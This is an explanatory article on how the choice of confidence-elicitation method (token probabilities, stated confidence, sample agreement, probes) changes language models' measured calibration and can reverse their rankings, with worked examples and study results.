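# How the method of measuring confidence affects which language models look better calibrated

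## What calibration means and why one model has several confidence scores

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that a language model's answer is right. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the answers are right. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. People use the scores to decide which answers to act on and which to check, so they will act on more wrong answers if the scores are too high and waste time checking right ones if the scores are too low.

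In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Anyone who wants to know which of two models is better calibrated therefore has to collect confidence scores first. There are several ways to collect them, and different methods can give different scores for the same answer.

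### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question normally gets the same answer. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), the answer can change from run to run.

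The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Long answers get small products simply because they are long, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. In this example, the root is 0.67.

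The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a string of words. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim but have different probabilities, and neither probability is by definition the chance that the claim is true. Nothing else in the process gives that chance directly, so an evaluator has to construct it with an elicitation method, which is a procedure that turns the model's behaviour or internals into a confidence number.

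### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave a formal definition that work on language models still uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

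This is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. In a finite test set few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into $M$ bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

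$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The best possible ECE is zero. ECE depends only on how closely average confidence matches accuracy within each bin. It treats overconfidence and underconfidence the same, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a comparison of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. ECE also varies with the number of bins, which researchers are free to choose.

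The Brier score does without bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. An answer with confidence 0.7 contributes 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true chance of being right. A model can improve its score by matching its overall confidence more closely to its accuracy or by moving right answers towards 1 and wrong ones towards 0, and the score alone does not show which of these occurred.

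Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence in a randomly drawn right answer, $c^{-}$ the confidence in a randomly drawn wrong one, and a tie counts as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one answer of each sort, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. A coin flip gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so an evaluator could halve every one of them and AUROC would stay put.

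Three invented models, each right on 70 of 100 questions, show how far the measures can come apart (with ten equal bins for ECE):

| Confidence pattern | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on right answers, 0.98 on wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.40 on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

A model that always reports its average accuracy has perfect calibration and no discrimination. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, and every right answer ties with every wrong one. The model with scores of 0.99 and 0.98 has the opposite defect, because it ranks every right answer above every wrong one but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score because a score can be well calibrated on average and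 still fail to separate successes from failures.

Real models can behave much like the constant forecaster. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for its confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and then recalibrated the scores by fitting a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on labelled data. ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.015. Their own metric, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to answer and when to abstain. It rose from −2.97 to 0.02, but a model that never answers scores 0. The recalibrated scores were therefore nearly calibrated but almost useless for deciding when to answer.

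The example also shows that much of a bad ECE can come from the scale of the scores. ECE and the Brier score treat each number as a probability, but some elicitation methods produce numbers that shouldn't be read that way. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the percentages that models write are often off-scale, and agreement among a handful of repeated answers can take only a few values.

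### Four elicitation methods and the access they need

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities in the product above, usually with the correction for length. On a multiple-choice question, it can be just the probability of the chosen letter. The evaluator needs the logarithms of the token probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but for a closed model they are available only if the company returns them through its API, the interface that outside programs use to access the model. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. It requires the same access.

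Stated confidence is the number a model writes, such as "85%", when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. The evaluator needs only the model's text output and can get both the answer and the number in one call per question.

To measure sample agreement, the evaluator asks the model the same question many times with random sampling and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. This method also needs only the model's text output, but it requires many calls per question. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question and had another model group them by meaning.

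A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes text. Training a probe requires the model's weights, or other access to its internals, and a set of graded answers.

The methods overlap somewhat. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, also used a second model to judge confidence from hedging words such as "probably" in the first model's reply, which again requires only text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) instead uses the logprobs of the digits in a stated percentage to average over the digits the model might have written, so an evaluator cannot get this form of stated confidence from text alone.

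The four methods get their scores from different sources: the probability of a string, a number written in the reply, a frequency over many runs, and the output of a separate classifier. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe token and stated confidence as "not interchangeable", because a model can be well calibrated by either one and badly by the other.

### Two models, two winners

Two hypothetical models, A and B, answer the same questions, and each gets 70% right. When a prompt asks for confidence, A always states 95% and B always states 75%. Token confidence is 0.72 for all of A's answers and 0.90 for all of B's. Because each score is constant, all of a model's answers fall in one bin, and ECE is the distance between the score and 0.70.

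| | ECE, stated | ECE, token | Brier, stated | Brier, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.273 | 0.210 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.250 |

B is better calibrated by stated confidence and A is better calibrated by token confidence. This is called a ranking reversal, because the models, questions and answers stay the same and only the measurement changes. The Brier score reverses too. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$, this score equals $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. AUROC is 0.5 in all four cases, so it cannot break the tie. Accuracy cannot break it either. It often distorts calibration comparisons between real models, but here it is equal by construction. The question of which model is better calibrated therefore has no answer unless the method of measuring confidence is specified.

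If A's provider hides logprobs, the evaluator cannot compute A's token score of 0.02. The evaluator might then compare A's stated score of 0.25 with B's token score of 0.20, so that B appears better calibrated by 0.05.

Both entries are correct, but the 0.05 difference between them is almost meaningless as a comparison of the models, because the table sets A's stated confidence against B's token confidence. B's ECE is 0.20 lower than A's when both are measured by stated confidence (0.05 against 0.25), but 0.18 higher when both are measured by token confidence (0.20 against 0.02). A reader can't see this reversal from the table. If B's provider had hidden its logprobs instead, the table would have compared A's token score of 0.02 with B's stated score of 0.05, and A would have looked better calibrated.

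Wang and colleagues found two real models that behave much like A and B on SimpleQA, with sample agreement in place of token confidence. By stated confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.203, the lowest of five closed models, and GPT-5.4 had 0.515. By sample agreement, Claude's ECE was 0.353, third lowest of the five, and GPT-5.4's was 0.198. Claude's repeated answers agreed with one another about 84% of the time on average, although only 48% of its answers were right, and its stated confidence happened to be closer to that 48%. GPT-5.4 was less accurate, at 34%, which affects the size of these gaps. But each model's accuracy was the same under both methods, so the difference in accuracy cannot by itself explain why their order reversed.

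### Three forms of the confound

A confound is a second difference between the things being compared that could produce the observed result on its own. If the patients who get a new drug are younger than those who don't, age is a confound, because younger patients might have recovered faster anyway. When an evaluator compares two models' calibration to see the effect of changing the model, the way confidence is measured can change too, and that difference is a confound.

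The mixed table above shows the confound in its plainest form, since it uses different methods for different models. This tends to happen because researchers have less access to some models, not because they are careless. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024), for example, uses one set of methods for open-weight models, based on their raw output scores, and another for closed-weight models, including prompting the model to assess its own answer. This is reasonable for comparing the methods, which was one purpose of the study, but it would be misleading to rank the models by taking one row from each set.

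Even a table that uses a single method throughout can make some models look better calibrated because the method suits them better. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, raw token confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions for GPT-4o Mini and on 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B. Among the answers that all score 1.0, token confidence cannot separate right from wrong. Stated confidence also works poorly for some models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had to drop a hypothesis about a base model, one with only the initial text-prediction training, because the model produced no stated confidence at all when given text to continue.

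The bias can also make a model look better than it is. When Tao and colleagues used hedging words to score confidence in 80 models, small models did surprisingly well on AUROC. Many of their replies ignored the instructions, and the judge model rated those replies as highly uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones by detecting bad formatting.

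If GPT-4o Mini's token probabilities cluster at 1.0, a fair test of token confidence should record that. The choice of method becomes a confound when the result is used to claim that one model is better calibrated than another overall, because the model that scored worse may do better under a different method. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) cites five earlier papers for the finding that the relative performance of token and stated confidence varies across models and tasks.

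The last form is the hardest to spot because the studies report the same method by name. A protocol is the full set of choices within a method: the prompt, the scale, the decoding, the way of combining token probabilities, and the rule for grading answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token confidence. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of prompt affected how the answers ranked by confidence as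 well as the overall level of confidence. Two papers could therefore both report "token confidence" for one of these models and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is underconfident or overconfident.

Stated confidence has the same problem, and the protocol can determine which model scores better. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues first asked each model for one answer and its confidence. Grok-3-Mini scored −0.86 on BAS, where higher is better, and Llama 3.3 70B scored −2.97. They then asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the most probable. Llama moved ahead, with −0.25 to Grok-3-Mini's −0.50, although accuracy hardly changed with the prompt. BAS penalizes confident mistakes severely (a wrong answer at 0.99 loses about 3.6 points, while a right one gains 0.99), and under the single-answer prompt Llama gave many of its wrong answers a confidence close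 to 1. It therefore had the most to gain from a prompt that spreads confidence over several candidates.

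## The case for token probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a language model has to compute in order to write anything. An evaluator who can read the logprobs gets a score from the same run that produced the answer, without asking a further question whose wording might affect the result. The score is also continuous, so it can separate answers that a coarser score would leave tied. Agreement among ten repeated answers, for example, moves in steps of a tenth.

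Token probabilities also have a direct link to the model's behaviour. If the first token of "Canberra" has a probability of 0.7, about 70% of randomly sampled answers will begin with it. In writing, however, a model can state 70% confidence in an answer it would give every time.

### Turning token probabilities into one score

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence likelihood is the product of these probabilities, and the length-normalized likelihood is their geometric mean, which is the cube root of that product. Exponentiating the average log-probability gives the same number. Some researchers instead use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and others use only the first token's probability.

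| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | cube root of 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Average token probability | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.73 |
| First-token probability | 0.9 | 0.90 |

If half of such answers are right, the model is underconfident by 0.14 according to the first row and overconfident by 0.40 according to the last.

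*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, because harder programming problems need longer answers and a sum would partly measure length. But averaging lets padding raise the score. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 scores 0.5. If the model puts three predictable tokens in front of it, each with probability 0.99, the geometric mean rises to 0.83, although the answer token still has probability 0.5.

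Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this, because the answer can be a single letter. The evaluator usually divides the probability of the chosen letter by the total for all the letters on offer:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{chosen letter})}{\sum_{k} p(\text{letter } k)}$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to A, B, C and D, and the remaining 0.25 to other tokens such as "The", the confidence in A is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

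P(True) uses the same kind of normalization, applied to the model's verdict on a proposed answer:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}$$

If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The token probabilities of the three-token answer in the table don't determine its P(True), because P(True) comes from a second prompt.

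### Why training should produce calibrated probabilities

During its initial training, a model's loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to reduce this loss. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, and suppose that answer is right 60% of the time. If the model changed 0.7 to $q$ and rescaled its other answers to match, the part of the average loss that depends on $q$ would be

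$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Lowering $q$ from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so training to minimize it should produce this change if the change is easy to learn.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated over a set of possible answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn when the model can predict its distribution of answers from the question alone. A model can do this almost automatically for a lettered question it answers directly, because the distribution over answers is the distribution over the next token. It tends not to be able to do this for a maths problem it has to work through, because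 the final answer is hard to predict before doing the working. The argument also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a reward instead of this loss.

### Early evidence, and how it has held up

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to predict text. They took multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench (a large collection of tasks), MMLU and three other sets, labeled the options with letters, and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. They calculated ECE using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five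 example questions with answers.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the models had to write out an option instead of its letter, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

The same researchers introduced P(True) for open questions. The models answered trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming tasks and a word-completion test, and then judged their own answers. Without worked examples of these judgments, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was well calibrated, though AUROC improved less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with code and maths. On some of these tasks, good calibration by the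 smaller models means little, because they got almost every question wrong and a P(True) near zero was enough to make them well calibrated.

Later work supports the multiple-choice result for base models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured token confidence in three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks and found ECE between 0.005 and 0.084. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on open questions and found that nearly all base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They therefore did not reproduce the advantage of size that Kadavath and colleagues reported. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer from 50 samples instead of reading it from the tokens.

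### Several wordings of one answer

Measuring confidence on an open question can require sampling because no single string counts as the answer. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" each take a share of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and showed that it can change which answer scores highest. One question in the paper is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model will put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, and the wrong option "Puddle" can score higher.

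One correction divides the probability of an option given the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", so that an option isn't ranked lower just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% with raw probability to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues. The correction is of little use for calibration because the resulting ratio can exceed 1.

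*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) offers a partial defence of token probabilities. If the total probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition between wordings can't change which option wins. But it can still distort the confidence. Suppose the top option has 0.55, the second has 0.15 and unlisted strings have 0.30. The gap is 0.40, so the top option still wins. If all the unlisted strings are rewordings of that option, the model's probability for that answer is 0.85, and a token score of 0.55 is far too low.

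Lettered options are the simplest remedy, and Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial that the model see the options before choosing. The evaluator still has to read the right token, because chat models often start with a phrase instead of a letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities heavily misrepresent the answer the model goes on to write. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, and Llama2-7b-Chat's was 34.9% and 43.1%. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 showed almost no difference, at 53.2% and 53.6%. These are old, small models, but it is still worth checking the first token against the written answer, because a first-token confidence can belong to an answer the model never gave.

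P(True) is a better defence of token probabilities for open questions. The model is asked whether a claim is true, so the probability of the claim's particular wording no longer enters the calculation. However, this requires asking the model an extra question. Like other token scores, P(True) also depends on the preceding text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

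### After written reasoning

Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's token probability measures. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning, the overall probability of an answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The probability of the final answer token depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, and it leaves out how likely that reasoning was. Suppose 60% of runs produce reasoning that ends in 42 and 40% produce reasoning that ends in 48. The model then only has to copy the number from its reasoning, so the final token might have a probability of 0.99 in every run, but the overall probability of 42 is still about 0.60.

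Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, first with the letter alone and then with step-by-step reasoning followed by the letter. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. ECE got worse in five of them, rising from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, but improved for GPT-4o (0.13 to 0.11) and GPT-4o-mini (0.21 to 0.18). On the questions where a model chose the same letter both ways, ECE rose in all seven, including GPT-4o (0.07 to 0.09). Accuracy on those questions is the same with and without reasoning, so the increase comes entirely from the higher confidence.

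A defender could reply that confidence should rise after reasoning. *CALIBER* argues that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right, and the reasoning is evidence about that. This is a fair point about what the score should measure, but the final token often doesn't measure it. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of maths word problems. Qwen3-8B-Thinking was right on 95.8%, 81.0% and 97.2% of the problems in the three sets, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028. Each ECE is exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be if confidence were always 1.

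Ma and colleagues' remedy is to average token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, average token probability tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. In all 15 combinations of model and problem set, averaging over the full response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.053.

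However, the averages may be well calibrated partly by luck. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.124 on GSM8K (77.5% accuracy), 0.068 on SVAMP (82.0%) and 0.636 on GSMHard (25.8%). If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.89 to 0.90 on all three sets. A score that stays near 0.89 will look well calibrated wherever accuracy is near 89%. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with token confidence above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right.

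Differences in token confidence between responses may also largely reflect their length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined DeepConf, a method that averages a token-level confidence score over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa sampled 16 responses to each of 500 maths problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well the score separated right from wrong responses to the same problem. AUROC was 0.585 on one benchmark and 0.625 on the other, while preferring shorter responses gave 0.715 and 0.636. When Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, close to chance.

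This is partly because confidence drifts slowly up and down as the text goes on, so a longer response has more chances to reach a low point. But Mallappa reports that the plain average also fell to chance once length was controlled for. That is a serious problem for scores taken from the reasoning text, although the evidence comes from one small model, and only 127 problems had both right and wrong responses to compare. The evidence also concerns choosing between responses to the same problem. A calibration study compares answers to different problems, where a link between length and difficulty could be useful.

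P(True) is the other obvious reply, but its success varies by model. On GSMHard, Ma and colleagues found that using P(True) instead of the average over answer tokens cut ECE from 0.622 to 0.333 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.725 to 0.251 for Llama 3.2 3B. ECE fell only from 0.637 to 0.634 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and from 0.190 to 0.183 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. Switching to P(True) would therefore lower the Llama models' measured ECE and barely change the others'. Adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original response, instead of using a new prompt, gave similar calibration and avoided 88% of the extra token processing.

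Ma and colleagues got the lowest ECE on GSMHard, for all five models, by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the answer token's probabilities changed while the written reasoning stayed fixed. ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.188. The researchers used 100 graded examples to choose how much of the network to switch off for each model and problem set, an advantage the other methods lacked.

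### After post-training

Proskurina and colleagues compared their three base models with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They turned the likelihoods of the answer options into probabilities that sum to 1 and computed ECE from the highest. It rose in all nine comparisons:

| Token ECE, base → instruction-tuned | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
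| Mistral-7B | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

The spread of each model's probability over the options, measured from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares), also fell in all nine comparisons. For Qwen on MMLU it fell from 0.430 to 0.131, so the tuned model was much more confident, but its accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 57.4% to 69.2%, but its confidence rose by more, and its ECE tripled.

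This counts against the claim that token probabilities are naturally calibrated, since most people use post-trained models. It is less clearly a reason to prefer stated confidence. In the same study, token confidence had the lower ECE in 17 of 18 cases, and the two tied in the other. Half of those cases involve base models, which are not trained to follow a request for a probability, so the instruction-tuned half is the fairer test. In that half, token confidence had the lower ECE in eight of nine cases, though sometimes by a small margin, such as 0.102 against 0.119 for Mistral on ARC-Easy.

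The comparison treats post-training as a single step, but Nakkiran and colleagues used sampled answers to examine two stages separately in a family of Mistral models. The version tuned only on example replies was better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between replies. This fits their theory, since only the first stage uses the original training loss. Researchers still dispute how much post-training harms calibration in general.

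If post-training mainly sharpens the distribution, an evaluator can try to flatten it again. Temperature scaling does this with a single number $\tau$:

$$p_k(\tau) = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With $\tau = 2.5$, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 becomes about 0.86 to 0.14. Kadavath and colleagues found that this temperature largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

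Newer models need different temperatures. Ma and colleagues fitted values of 1.82 to 2.37 for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the problem set, and 3.88 to 4.48 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They also tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.091, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064. As few as 50 graded examples gave much of the benefit. But isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the raw scores didn't.

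The fitted maps also transferred badly. A map fitted to Llama on GSM8K reduced Llama's ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but the map fitted on GSMHard increased its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying Qwen's GSM8K map to Llama on the same problems increased ECE by 0.458 with isotonic regression and by 0.658 with temperature scaling. Comparing recalibrated models therefore requires graded answers from each one, preferably on questions as hard as those in the test.

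## The case for asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence works on every API, so an evaluator can use the same prompt to measure confidence in a closed model and in one with public weights. Evaluators often can't measure both using token confidence.

Stated confidence, such as a percentage after an answer, also applies to the answer's claim rather than its wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false but can have high token probabilities because each word follows naturally from the words before it.

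People who use a chatbot see its text, not its logprobs. If the text gives 95% confidence for answers that are right 60% of the time, good token calibration does not protect them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) adds that people without technical training can ask for confidence in ordinary language and choose their own scale, such as 1 to 5. Stated confidence is the right measure for testing whether users can trust a model's statements about its own reliability.

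### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right in the same reply. An evaluator can also ask for the answer first and the probability in a second call, which either continues the conversation or starts a new one with only the question and the proposed answer. Xiong and colleagues tried a new conversation because people often spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. They also tried asking for a confidence in each step of a solution and multiplying the results. Ten steps at 95% give about 60%, so this method produces low confidence in long solutions even when the model reports high confidence in every step.

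A prompt can also ask for several guesses and a probability for each, as Wu and colleagues' prompt does on SimpleQA. Only one of several conflicting guesses can be right, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1. The more probability the model gives to the other guesses, the less is left for its top guess. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took the idea from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives.

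A model can also express its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and used a survey of 123 people to turn each phrase into a number. In a second version, they replaced the survey numbers with the share of answers given with each phrase that were right in a graded set, which is a form of recalibration. If the model hedges freely instead of choosing from a list, the evaluator needs a second model to score the hedges, as in Tao and colleagues' study.

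Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, show how much the choice can matter:

| What the prompt asks for | ECE |
|---|---|
| One guess and its probability, one call | 0.234 |
| One guess, then its probability in a second call | 0.340 |
| Four guesses with probabilities, one call | 0.065 |
| Four guesses, then their probabilities in a second call | 0.130 |
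| A phrase, with numbers from the survey | 0.166 |
| A phrase, with numbers from graded answers | 0.064 |

The model's answers can change with the prompt, so some of this fivefold range may come from differences in accuracy.

### Lin, Tian and Xiong

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. Then they tested it on two other kinds of problem. Some had many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the others involved multiplication and division. These are the Brier scores:

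| | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token confidence | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One constant confidence | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best on problems with many right answers, where the right answers split the token probability and each gets little of it. On multiplication and division, it did worse than token confidence and no better than giving every answer the same confidence. These results support the argument from meaning, but they don't show that stated confidence is better in general.

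Tian and colleagues asked chat models to state their confidence, without training them for the task. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and on all 817 from TruthfulQA. Asking GPT-4 for one guess and its probability gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on TriviaQA, 0.201 on SciQ and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.078, 0.219 and 0.445 for the baseline. Asking for four guesses gave 0.041, 0.056 and 0.198.

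The paper describes the baseline as the model's conditional probability, but most of these models did not offer logprobs. The researchers instead used sample agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. They also kept each closed model's default sampling settings. For Claude, this meant drawing only from the most probable tokens, up to 70% of the total probability, which makes repeated answers agree more. The study is therefore weaker evidence against token confidence than its abstract suggests.

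It also contains an early example of two models changing rank when confidence is measured differently. On SciQ, Claude 1 had a lower ECE than GPT-3.5 when confidence was measured by sample agreement (0.216 against 0.256), but a higher one when the models gave one guess and stated their confidence in it (0.265 against 0.234). The two models also changed places on TruthfulQA.

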